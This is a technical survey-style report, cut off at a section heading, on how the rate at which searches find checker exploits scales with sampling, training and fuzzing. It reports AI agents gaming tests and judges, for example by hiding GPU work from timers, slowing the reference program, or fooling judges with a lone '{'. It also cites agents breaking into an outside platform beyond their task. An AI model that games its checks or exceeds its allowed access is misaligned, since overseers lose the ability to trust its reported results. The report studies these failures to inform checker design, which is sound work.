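# How the rate of checker-exploit discovery scales with optimization pressure

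## What counts as a checker exploit, and which rate is meant

A checker exploit is an output that does not do the task but that an automatic checker accepts, or scores highly, because of a flaw in the checker. The checker may be a program, a test suite, a proof verifier or a language model acting as a judge. Exploits turn up wherever a search produces many candidates and automatically selects which ones to keep. Evolutionary computation does this by breeding programs or designs over generations. Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one the checker scores highest. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard way of teaching language models to reason, trains a model on its own outputs and uses the checker's verdict as the reward. If larger searches find exploits more often, developers would like to know how much more often before paying for one.

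*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of checkers for robots, describes a checker as a mapping from a context and a candidate to a score. According to the survey, a checker's errors tend to average out when it only ranks candidates produced without reference to its score, but when a search optimizes for the score, one rare region of wrong scores is enough to make it unusable.

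### When passing the check is the goal

Much of the older work on this problem concerns scores that stand in for something else. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) optimized language models against learned reward models, which imperfectly predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A larger reward model replaced the human judge, and its scores first rose and then fell as optimization continued.

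Other tasks, such as writing a verifiable proof or making code run faster, seem to leave no such gap. If the checker worked exactly as its designers intended, any output that passed would be a success. When an output passes without succeeding, the fault must therefore be in the checker's implementation.

Mathematical proof is the clearest example. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small core program called the kernel certifies that a proof establishes a given formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0. The bug was in the software around the kernel, not in the standard of proof, and it let a command named "apply?" report success although no theorem had passed the kernel in the ordinary way. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving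 model, relied on this bug.

### Where the line runs

Reward hacking is a broader category than checker exploits and includes any unintended way of scoring well. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, uses the now-common definition that an agent obtains reward without accomplishing the intended task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) uses the term broadly enough to include chatbots that kept mentioning goblins because a reward model for a "nerdy" persona had scored such answers higher.

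An output is a checker exploit if a bug-free version of the same check would have rejected it. Otherwise, the problem is a badly chosen metric, a leaked answer or a broken rule. For example, an early Lean version of one problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, contained assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof passes. This isn't a checker exploit, because the person who translated the problem into Lean wrote down the wrong goal, and a bug-free kernel would also accept the proof.

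Four cases test the question.

- **A judge model accepts a lone "{" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem**, a flaw that Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured in several judges. The judge's job is to compare the answer with a reference, and a judge that did this properly would reject a bracket. This is a checker exploit.
- **A timing bug makes code look fast.** *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained to speed up programs for graphics processors. The timer watched only the main queue of work on the processor, and the model's programs moved their work to other queues. Of 250 generated programs, 82 did this, for an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. A timer that waited for every queue would have exposed them, so this too is a checker exploit.
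- **An agent copies the solution from the web or from a project's version history.** The copied code works, and a flawless test suite would pass it. The answer leaked. It is reward hacking, and it says a lot about a benchmark, but the checker judged the output correctly.
- **Agents attack a machine outside the task**, as OpenAI agents did in July 2026 in the multi-day hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined. The break-in violated a rule, whatever the checker made of the results. The same agents also worked on tricking the scorer into accepting cheats, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, and that part would count as a checker exploit wherever it succeeded.

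Some cases are hard to classify. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of graphics-processor code from NVIDIA, lists computing in 16-bit precision and converting the result to 32 bits as an exploit. It also allows lower precision on some problems that do not need all 32 bits, provided the result stays within tight tolerances. Whether the trick exploits a loose tolerance or is a sensible optimization depends on what the designers wanted, and sometimes they had not decided.

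The definition doesn't require intent, because an evolved circuit has none, but auditors of AI agents often do require it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) sorts passing runs into legitimate, unearned and violating, and a violation requires evidence of a mechanism, a knowing choice and relevance to the grade. An agent that puts its tests in the wrong file and passes anyway has an unearned pass, because the checker was too weak to catch the mistake. The violating category therefore excludes some checker exploits and includes many copied solutions. The evaluation organisation METR counts both exploited bugs and forbidden strategies as "cheating". These choices can change a measurement greatly. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes software tasks 11.3 hours long half the time if cheating counts as failure, but the estimate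 rises to more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

### Forms of optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a search optimizes the score. People measure it in samples, reasoning tokens, training steps, generations or agents, and also increase it by using a stronger model. These are different operations, so a result about one can't be assumed to hold for the others.

Drawing ten times as many samples from a fixed model doesn't change the chance that any one of them contains an exploit. Longer reasoning produces no more outputs, but it lets a model with access to some of the tests try several ideas before it submits. Training steps change the distribution of outputs by making rewarded ones more common. Successive generations in an evolutionary search have a similar effect because new candidates descend from high-scoring old ones. Adding agents is the same as adding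 samples if the agents work separately, but if they can exchange messages, one agent's discovery is available to all of them.

Using a stronger model replaces the searcher, and it is unclear whether this leads to more or less hacking. Rogero's review found mixed evidence. A report from the coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more, with GPT models as the exception. The benchmark ImpossibleBench showed the same trend, with Claude models as the exception. SpecBench, another benchmark, found less hacking in more capable models.

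A common yardstick would help, and the usual candidate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized distribution of outputs has moved from the starting one. For best-of-N sampling it has a closed form:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

A thousand samples thus come to about 6 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and 60,000 samples to about 10. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and that training needed far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gain or damage. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare methods, partly because a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. However, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that a single law in terms of KL closely fitted their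 data for both best-of-N and policy tilting, which reweights a model's outputs towards higher scores. Both studies used learned reward models, whose errors spread over all outputs. Neither shows how to convert between samples and training steps for a discrete bug in a test harness, which an output either triggers or does not.

### Four rates

Even with the exploit defined and the pressure fixed, "the rate of exploitation" can mean at least four things.

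- *Exploits per attempt*: the share of all outputs that are successful exploits. For a single kind of exploit this is the product of two quantities that Lyu and colleagues measure separately. Propensity is the share of a model's outputs that attempt the exploit before any further training, and the false-positive rate is the share of those wrong outputs that the checker accepts.
- *The chance of at least one exploit in the whole search*. With N independent attempts and a rate e per attempt, it equals 1 − (1 − e)^N.
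- *The number of distinct flaws found*, however often each one comes up.
- *The hacked share*: the fraction of accepted outputs that are exploits and not correct solutions.

Suppose a checker has exactly one flaw. Out of every 1,000 outputs from a model, 1 triggers the flaw, 99 are correct, and the checker rejects the other 900. After some training, 2 in 1,000 trigger the flaw and 598 are correct.

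| Search | Exploits per attempt | Chance of at least one | Expected distinct flaws | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 outputs, before training | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.095 | 1% |
| 1,000 outputs, before training | 0.1% | 63% | 0.63 | 1% |
| 100 outputs, after training | 0.2% | 18% | 0.18 | 0.33% |

Drawing ten times as many samples raises the chance of at least one exploit from 9.5% to 63%, but leaves exploits per attempt and the hacked share unchanged. Training doubles exploits per attempt, yet the hacked share falls by two thirds because correct answers increase faster. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), which gives the formal definition of the hacked share used here, controls the probability of hacks directly because the hacked share can fall even as exploits per attempt rise. The number of distinct flaws in this example can't exceed one, whatever the budget.

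Real searches reach extremes that the toy case does not. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors in reinforcement learning, cites a run in which a single flaw turned 94.26% of outputs into the words "Thought Process:". *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports 9 distinct cheating patterns in the fake proofs of a Lean prover, but this count doesn't show how often each pattern occurred. Lin and colleagues give both kinds of number for *SOL-ExecBench*. They flagged 14.5% of submissions, and their table of observed tricks has eight entries.

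One audit can produce two very different exploit rates. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to pass 1,968 benchmark tasks without solving them. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, an at-least-once rate of 16%. A judge model classed 75% of the 4,848 runs that passed the checker as hacks, a hacked share inflated by the instruction to cheat. Neither figure is a rate per attempt. Luo and colleagues also count a task as violated if any passing attempt on it was a violation, so more attempts on the same tasks can raise this count but never lower it.

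Other denominators are also used. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* cites both METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on one set of tasks and Cursor's finding that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on another set were retrieved answers. METR's figure includes failed hacks, while Cursor's excludes all failed runs and concerns leaked answers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) partly addresses this problem by giving its auditors a separate label for exploits that the agent found but the checker blocked. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) counts shortcuts per 250 tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a judge ticks off a list of criteria, reports the share of errors among criteria that the judge newly credited during training. Each choice is defensible, but the resulting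 percentages usually shouldn't be compared.

### The argument to test

The belief that bigger searches mean more exploits rests on an argument that people seldom write out. It has five premises:

1. The checker accepts some wrong outputs.
2. The search gives each of these outputs a non-zero chance of appearing.
3. More optimization pressure means more draws, or better-aimed ones.
4. The search keeps what it finds.
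5. The checker, and the searcher's willingness to use its flaws, do not change.

Therefore exploits become more likely as pressure grows, and at a predictable rate.

When independent draws from a fixed model each have a non-zero chance of hitting a flaw, the probability of a first discovery approaches one as the number of draws grows. The hacked share does not grow with more draws, as the table shows. It grows only if the search retains and builds on its exploits. A usable forecast of the first discovery also requires the chance per draw to be known and constant.

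The easiest premise to grant is that checkers accept some wrong outputs. *Checking the Checkers* collects training runs that went wrong against judge models and reward models, and one against a deterministic logic checker, where the reward and the true score diverged from about step 250. The premise that a model has a non-zero chance of producing such an output is harder to use, because that chance can be too small to matter within a given run's budget. Lyu and colleagues drew 174,760 outputs from a small model on mathematics problems and found only 19 that fell into any of 14 families of judge-fooling patterns, a combined rate of about one in 9,200.

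Knowing how the checker works can matter more than making more attempts. On one task in KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU code, the reported speedup was the reference program's running time divided by the candidate's, so an agent could raise its speedup by slowing the reference down. Zhong and colleagues found that none of 49 attempts made without seeing the checker's source code used this exploit, while agents that could read the code used it twice.

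Whether a search keeps an exploit depends on the kind of score. A pass-or-fail checker gives an exploit the same score as a legitimate solution, so best-of-N doesn't favor the exploit. If programs are scored on speed, however, one that hides its work from the timer can beat every legitimate program in the pool. In an ordinary evaluation, each attempt starts afresh, so nothing carries over from one attempt to the next.

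The word "predictable" depends on the premise of constancy, which already looks doubtful. On matched tasks from one coding benchmark, Luo and colleagues found violations on 24% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 and on 73% for the later Claude Fable 5, but on only 11% for Fable 5.1 in a separate comparison. They did not hold access to leaked answers constant between models, so the setup, as well as the model, may have contributed to the drop. Developers also repair checkers when they notice an exploit, often while the search is still running.

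## Many independent attempts on one fixed checker

Repeated sampling is the simplest form of optimization pressure. The model, the prompt and the checker stay fixed, and a developer draws n outputs without letting any of them influence the others. Let p be the rate of exploits per attempt. One output fails to be an exploit with probability 1 − p. Since the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply, and all n outputs fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one exploit is what remains:

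1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The approximation holds for small p because ln(1 − p) is then almost exactly −p. It depends only on the product np, which is the expected number of exploits in the search, so an exploit ten times rarer takes ten times as many attempts to find.

For an exploit with p = 1 in 100,000, np is 0.01 after 1,000 attempts, and the chance of finding the exploit at least once is about 1%. With 100,000 attempts, np is 1 and the chance is 63%. With a million attempts, np is 10, and only about one search in 22,000 misses the exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N sampling can return only outputs that the base model could already produce, so whether it finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws.

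### Why a constant rate looks like a threshold

Suppose a developer runs one search of each size. The searches with 1,000 and 10,000 attempts will probably find nothing, and the search with a million attempts will almost certainly find an exploit. p is the same in every search, even though the results make it look as if the model learned to cheat somewhere between 10,000 and a million attempts. The chance of finding an exploit climbs from 10% to 95% while the budget grows about 30-fold. People usually compare budgets in steps of ten or more, so most of the climb falls between two or three neighbouring points on their chart. On a linear scale, the curve has no threshold and is steepest at the first attempt, then flattens steadily.

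Even a developer who knew p exactly could not predict when the first exploit would appear. If p is 1 in 100,000, half of all searches find an exploit within about 69,000 attempts, but 5% find one within 5,100 and another 5% still have none after 300,000. In practice, the developer must also estimate p from a smaller pilot run, which adds error.

The tasks in a benchmark differ in p. The table below gives the share of tasks with at least one exploit in two cases. In the first, every task has p = 1 in 100,000. In the second, the tasks fall into five equal groups, with p decreasing in tenfold steps from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million.

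| Attempts per task | All tasks at 1 in 100,000 | Five groups, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 75% |

In the mixed case, each tenfold increase in attempts pushes roughly one more group past its threshold, so the total rises by about 20 points at a time rather than in one jump. A continuous spread of rates can produce a power law. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the condition for correct answers, and the same mathematics applies to exploits. If the density of p near zero behaves like p^(α − 1), the share of tasks without a hit shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). Iyengar cites *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, for roughly this kind of growth in the share of solved problems.

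Putting an audit's overall exploit rate into the formula will tend to overestimate how many tasks a larger search exploits, because the rate varies between tasks. The five rates in the table average about 1 in 4,500. With that average, the formula predicts exploits on 89% of tasks at 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is 35%. Iyengar found the same error with correct answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

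### What a pass-or-fail checker returns

An exploit in the pool does harm only if the search returns it. Let g be the chance that an output is correct and accepted, and h the chance that it is an exploit and accepted. Both get the same verdict, so the search can do no better than return an accepted output at random, or simply the first one. Either way, the returned output is an exploit with probability h/(g + h), provided that something passed. The chance that a search returns an exploit is therefore

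h/(g + h) × [1 − (1 − g − h)^n]

The bracketed term is the probability that at least one output passes. It approaches one as n grows, so the whole expression levels off at h/(g + h). Iyengar proves the matching result that correct answers make up g/(g + h) of accepted outputs for any number of samples.

With g = 0.3 and h = 0.0001, about one accepted output in 3,000 is an exploit. A million samples would contain around 100 exploits and 300,000 correct answers. More sampling makes it nearly certain that the pool contains an exploit, but the returned answer is no more likely to be one.

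Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that, because this share is constant, resampling until a test suite passes can't lower the probability that an accepted answer is wrong. They took solutions to short programming tasks from HumanEval and MBPP that had passed the original tests and ran them against much larger hidden test suites. Weaker models' accepted solutions failed the hidden tests more often. For several models, accuracy among accepted solutions was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so these models could not match GPT-4o with any number of samples. Most of the false passes were ordinary bugs that the original tests had missed, but the arithmetic is the same whatever caused the wrong answer.

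Iyengar later used the same kind of data to measure the share of each model's wrong answers that pass. Across 17 models on HumanEval, this share rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and produces far more correct solutions, so wrong answers make up less of what passes even though a larger share of them passes. h therefore depends on both the model and the checker, and a developer who changes the model has to measure it again.

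### Hard tasks collect the exploits

The constant share applies to one task at a time. Across a benchmark, the share of returned answers that are exploits can climb steeply. Suppose that half the tasks have g = 0.3 and the model can't solve the other half, so g = 0 there. The exploit works on every task, with h = 0.0001, and the search returns one accepted output per task if it finds any.

| Samples per task | Tasks returning a correct answer | Tasks returning an exploit | Hacked share of returned answers |
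|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 49% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 4.8% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 32% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

After ten samples, nearly every solvable task has a correct answer, so further sampling adds almost nothing on those tasks. An impossible task can pass only when a sample exploits the checker. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the benchmark's pass rate rises from about 50% to 82%, and all of that increase comes from exploits.

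The hacked share in this example depends heavily on how people count it. If they pool every accepted output from every task, it is 0.07% at any sample size, because the solvable tasks fill the pool with correct answers. In the same search, the share is 39% at 10,000 samples if they count one returned answer per task, as a user or a leaderboard would.

The example is extreme, but Stroebl and colleagues observed the same pattern on HumanEval. Although each attempt was independent, the first answer to pass was more likely to be wrong the more attempts it took. They traced this to the strongly bimodal difficulty of the tasks. The easy tasks passed within a few attempts, leaving the hard ones, where false passes were more likely. Their two-type model for Llama 3.1 8B puts 58% of tasks in an easy group with an 87% chance of a correct solution and the rest in a hard group with a 13% chance. In the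 model, the tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. An answer that passes on the first attempt is then wrong about 16% of the time, and one that first passes on the fifth attempt is wrong about 62% of the time.

This limits how many attempts are useful, even when computation is free. When Stroebl and colleagues treated a false pass as four times as harmful as a correct solution is beneficial, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. The share of false passes rose sharply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

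Human graders have since found a similar rise in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped prompts by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer, then had people check a sample of the accepted ones. Of those, 28% were wrong on prompts that needed two attempts, 35% on prompts that needed three or four, and 49% on prompts that needed five to eight. Two language models doing the same grading found the same trend but much lower error rates, 24% and 13% for the five-to-eight group. A team that relied on such a model to audit its search would see the problem growing but would badly underestimate it.

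### When an exploit outscores honest work

If a graded checker scores an exploit above every honest answer, best-of-N returns the exploit whenever it appears. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − h)^n, where h is the chance that a single sample is the exploit and n is the number of samples. It does not depend on g, the rate of correct answers. With g = 0.3 and h = 0.0001, a search with 10,000 samples returns the exploit in 63% of runs under a graded checker, compared with about one run in 3,000 under a pass-or-fail checker.

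*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) proves a more general version. Best-of-N depends almost entirely on roughly the top 1/N of scores. If a flaw affects only the top fraction δ of scores, it can change the average quality of the returned answer by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the full quality range. This is the at-least-one formula again, so such a flaw has little effect until N is around 1/δ. Ordinary tests of a reward model can easily miss the flaw because they average over all the model's scores.

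Their own survey of real data covered 65 combinations of benchmark task and learned reward model, with 32 candidate answers per prompt from each of four models. Accuracy rarely began to fall at larger N, and did so only in code generation. But a pool of 32 candidates can't reveal a flaw much rarer than one in 32, so the survey is weak evidence about large searches. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per problem, one reward model scored mathematics answers without seeing the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by 6 points at N = 256.

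*Tails that compete.* Learned reward models seldom have one flaw that outranks everything else. Their errors are spread out, and some wrong answers get moderately inflated scores while a few get very inflated ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, therefore treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. Correct answers usually score better on average, which decides the contest when n is small. When n is large, the spread of scores matters more. If wrong answers vary more, the best of them eventually overtakes the best correct one. For scores that follow bell curves, the crossover comes near

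n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

where μc and μw are the mean scores of correct and wrong answers, and σc and σw are their standard deviations. The exponential makes this number very sensitive. With means 2 points apart and standard deviations of 1 for correct and 1.5 for wrong answers, the crossover is at about 3,000 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.4, it moves to about 270,000.

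To test the theory, Yano and colleagues took 10,000 existing answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs covering mathematics, formal proof and programming. Six reward models scored the answers. For each sample size n, the researchers drew n answers from the pool, kept the highest-scoring one and repeated this 1,000 times. With the smallest reward model, increasing n from 32 to 8,192 raised accuracy over all problems from 32.6% to 37.3%, but lowered it from 15.8% to 3.7% on problems where reward hacking occurred. Three other reward models showed the same pattern.

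The fall is partly a selection effect, since the subset consists of problems on which the search failed in this way. In about 71% of the problem instances, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers the wider spread, a combination for which the theory predicts an eventual collapse. Yet total accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples, so for many problems either the crossover must lie beyond that budget or the bell curve must describe the extreme scores poorly. A discrete bug instead adds a small cluster of wrong answers at the very top of the score range, and the crossover then comes at about 1/h samples, however well the reward model separates the other answers.

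*Robots that plan with a faulty simulator.* Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, controlled the checker's errors exactly. Their robot model used camera images and an instruction to generate N candidate arm movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each movement and scored it half on safety and half on progress. The robot followed the highest-scoring movement for five control steps before choosing again. The researchers introduced errors only into the predicting simulator, either by adding about 10 cm of noise to object positions or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They ran 60 task cases ten times each, with N from 1 to 75.

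In one task the robot had to place a banana, and the predicting simulator underestimated the arm's response. Safety violations rose from 4 of 10 episodes at N = 5 to 8 of 10 at N = 50, although the robot completed the task every time. With so few episodes, chance could explain the increase, and the researchers chose their examples after seeing the results. Across all 60 cases and all three kinds of simulator error, violations fell slightly, from 10.3% at N = 1 to 9.1% at N = 75. A perfect simulator would have reduced them to 4.5%, so on average the errors cancelled most of the safety gain from a wider search.

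A count of individual decisions gives better evidence that larger N finds more checker errors. Khattar and colleagues separated unsafe movements that the simulator recognised but accepted because they made progress from unsafe movements that it predicted to be safe. Only the second kind exploits a flaw in the prediction. They used saved sets of 75 candidates, discarded any candidate predicted to be unsafe, and counted 95 decisions with a missed violation at N = 5 and 161 at N = 75. Some of the increase may come from 268 decisions that they left out at N = 5 because no candidate was predicted to be safe. With the two arm-response errors, the count rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42 as N grew. An episode can include 40 decisions, so even a rare miss has many chances to happen.

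Sampling more candidates (a larger N) puts optimization pressure on a checker only if the checker's score decides which candidate is chosen. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), one language model proposed N actions at every turn of a command-line task, and a second model chose the one most likely to make genuine progress. The paper tested N = 4 and N = 8 and reported accuracy gains of 5–10%. The second model had no access to the benchmark's verdict, so doubling N gave the agent no extra attempts at the benchmark's tests.

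### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that p is fixed and that attempts are independent. These assumptions can hold for repeated samples from one model on one task, but they fail when someone pools tasks of different difficulty. A run of failures is then evidence that the task is hard, so further attempts at it are less likely than average to produce a correct answer.

Adding a second model doesn't restore independence, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH. Treating the failures of two models as independent overstated the benefit of mixing them by up to about 7 points. If models also tend to find exploits on the same tasks, splitting a budget between two of them will reveal exploits on fewer additional tasks than the formula predicts.

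Checkers share mistakes as well. If eight judge models each accepted half of all wrong answers and their errors were independent, at least six would accept the same wrong answer about one time in seven. Iyengar found that at least six of eight judges accepted a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Taking a majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the rate by a quarter. A developer therefore can't calculate a panel's false-positive rate by multiplying its members' rates.

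Attempts can also affect each other directly. If they share a machine, an attempt that overwrites a test file changes the checker for all the others. If later attempts can read what earlier ones found, p rises during the search.

p covers all of a checker's flaws together. When each output can trigger at most one flaw, p is the sum of the flaws' separate rates. The first exploit usually comes from the most common flaw, so a search can find one early and then keep producing the same one for a long time, while rarer flaws take far more attempts to appear even once.

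## How many new flaws more fuzzing finds

Software testers have good data from fuzzing on how fast a program's rarer flaws turn up. Fuzzing means running a program on millions of automatically generated inputs and recording the ones that trigger a fault. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a pool of sample inputs called seeds. It picks a seed, changes it at random and runs the program on the result, while extra instructions in the program record which parts of the code the run reached. If the run reached new code, the fuzzer adds the input to the pool as a new seed.

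Böhme and Cadar (2020), in *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections*, explain that this feedback takes the fuzzer gradually deeper into the program. A black-box fuzzer lacks this feedback and draws every input from the same distribution, much like repeated sampling from a fixed language model. Böhme and Cadar also describe sanitizers, which insert checks that expose silent faults, such as reading past the end of an array.

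### New flaws and faster searches

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, measured how much fuzzing gains from extra machines. They ran two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on nearly 300 open-source programs for more than four CPU years. LibFuzzer spent six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software, and on each of 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with a known vulnerability. AFL spent four days on each of five other programs and 90 days on a sixth, libxml2. They repeated each run between 4 and 20 times, and the libxml2 runs took more than half the computing time.

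Böhme and Falk found that, within a fixed time, each further flaw takes a constant multiple of the machines already in use. If doubling the machines turns up one more flaw, the next one takes another doubling. By contrast, k times as many machines find the same flaws in 1/k of the time. They call both results empirical laws. This report calls the first the new-flaw law and the second the speed-up law.

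Suppose a hundredfold increase in machines finds five new flaws. That is log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 doublings, so each doubling finds 5/6.64 ≈ 0.75 new flaws on average, and each new flaw requires about 2.5 times as many machines. Finding another five would take another hundredfold increase, to 10,000 times the original number. Böhme and Falk use the same example in their introduction but put the chance that the next doubling finds a flaw at about 15% or less. They don't derive this figure, but it equals 1/6.64, the expected yield per doubling if the hundredfold increase had found one flaw instead of five. With an expected yield of 0.75 and independent discoveries, the chance of at least one new flaw is about 53%.

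The new-flaw law predicts that the number of flaws found rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of machines. On the test suite with known vulnerabilities, the line had an R-squared (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) of 98.6% for one-minute campaigns and 97.3% for eight-minute campaigns. R-squared was 98.8% for the number of OSS-Fuzz campaigns that ended in a crash. Code coverage under LibFuzzer fitted about as well. Under AFL, the pool of useful inputs grew along a straight line for three of the six programs and more slowly for the other three.

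High R-squared values are easy to get here because the counts are cumulative, so they rise smoothly whatever the underlying law, and because the OSS-Fuzz crash data cover only an eightfold range of machines. A slowly growing power law might have fitted nearly as well. LibFuzzer also stops at the first crash, so the flaw count for the test suite is the number of its 25 programs that had crashed. That count is evidence about flaws spread over many programs and may not describe a single program with many flaws.

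Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing every time stamp in the records of their runs by the number of machines, as if one machine had worked that much faster. On 512 machines, LibFuzzer would have made 166 OSS-Fuzz campaigns crash in under a minute instead of almost six hours. This result had to agree with the speed-up law, because dividing all the times by 512 makes every discovery 512 times earlier.

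Rescaling also assumes that each fuzzer immediately receives every useful input the others find. In a preliminary experiment with fuzzers that actually ran in parallel, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers with separate pools did not scale much better than 32 black-box fuzzers.

Two other choices limit how widely the results apply. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, the researchers removed the projects' own seeds because LibFuzzer often stopped finding new code soon after starting with them. The data therefore describe the early part of a search on a fresh target. Each comparison also used the same fuzzer throughout. Cornelius Aschermann, a practitioner whom Böhme and Falk quote, objected that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude.

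### Where the logarithm comes from

Let pᵢ be the chance that a single input triggers flaw i. Adding up the at-least-one formula over all the flaws gives the expected number of distinct flaws found after n inputs:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n] ≈ Σ [1 − e^(−npᵢ)]

Each term is close to zero when n is far below 1/pᵢ and close to one when n is far above it, so after n inputs the search has found roughly the flaws with a rate above 1/n.

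Now suppose that the rates are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, from a highest rate p_max down to a lowest rate p_min. If there are c flaws for every factor of e in rarity, then c·dp/p flaws have a rate between p and p + dp. The sum becomes an integral from p_min to p_max:

S(n) ≈ c ∫ (1 − e^(−np)) dp/p

Its slope against ln n is simpler, because differentiation cancels the 1/p:

dS/d(ln n) = c ∫ n e^(−np) dp = c [e^(−n·p_min) − e^(−n·p_max)]

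When n is far above 1/p_max and far below 1/p_min, the bracket is almost exactly one, and the slope is the constant c. S(n) therefore grows like c ln n, and multiplying the inputs by k adds c ln k flaws. In the example above, c is 5/ln(100), or about 1.09. The growth is logarithmic because a tenfold larger search reaches flaws ten times rarer, and each order of magnitude in probability contains the same number of flaws.

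Rates unsurprisingly range over many orders of magnitude. For example, a flaw that needs three independent coincidences, each with a 1 in 100 chance, has a rate of 1 in a million. But the rates need not be spread evenly across that range. The table shows the expected number of distinct flaws found in three imaginary checkers. In the first and last, the rates fall in tenfold steps from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million.

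| Inputs | 10 flaws at each of five rates | 50 flaws, all at 1 in 100,000 | 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 flaws, with more at the rarer rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 27 | 32 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 37 | 50 | 27 |

If flaws are spread evenly across levels of rarity, every tenfold increase in inputs finds ten more. If all flaws are equally rare, most of them turn up between 10,000 and a million inputs, and none remain after that. If rarer flaws are more numerous, each tenfold increase finds about twice as many new flaws as the one before, so the new-flaw law underestimates how many a larger search will find.

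Böhme and Falk state that their law depends on flaw rates roughly following a power law. This condition is too loose, because the last column also follows a power law. In their simulation, they drew the rates evenly over 32 doublings, the special case that produces a logarithm. On a logarithmic axis, the simulated curve was nearly straight with 1,000 flaws and had the S shape of the at-least-one formula with a single flaw.

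A checker with only three or four flaws will produce a few jumps at irregular intervals, even if the flaws come from an even spread. Pooling many such checkers smooths out the jumps, as happened with the 25 programs in the test suite. A developer with hundreds of tasks, each with its own tests, might see a logarithmic curve for the whole set but couldn't use it to predict when any one task's tests will fail.

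### How far a fuzzing curve can be extended

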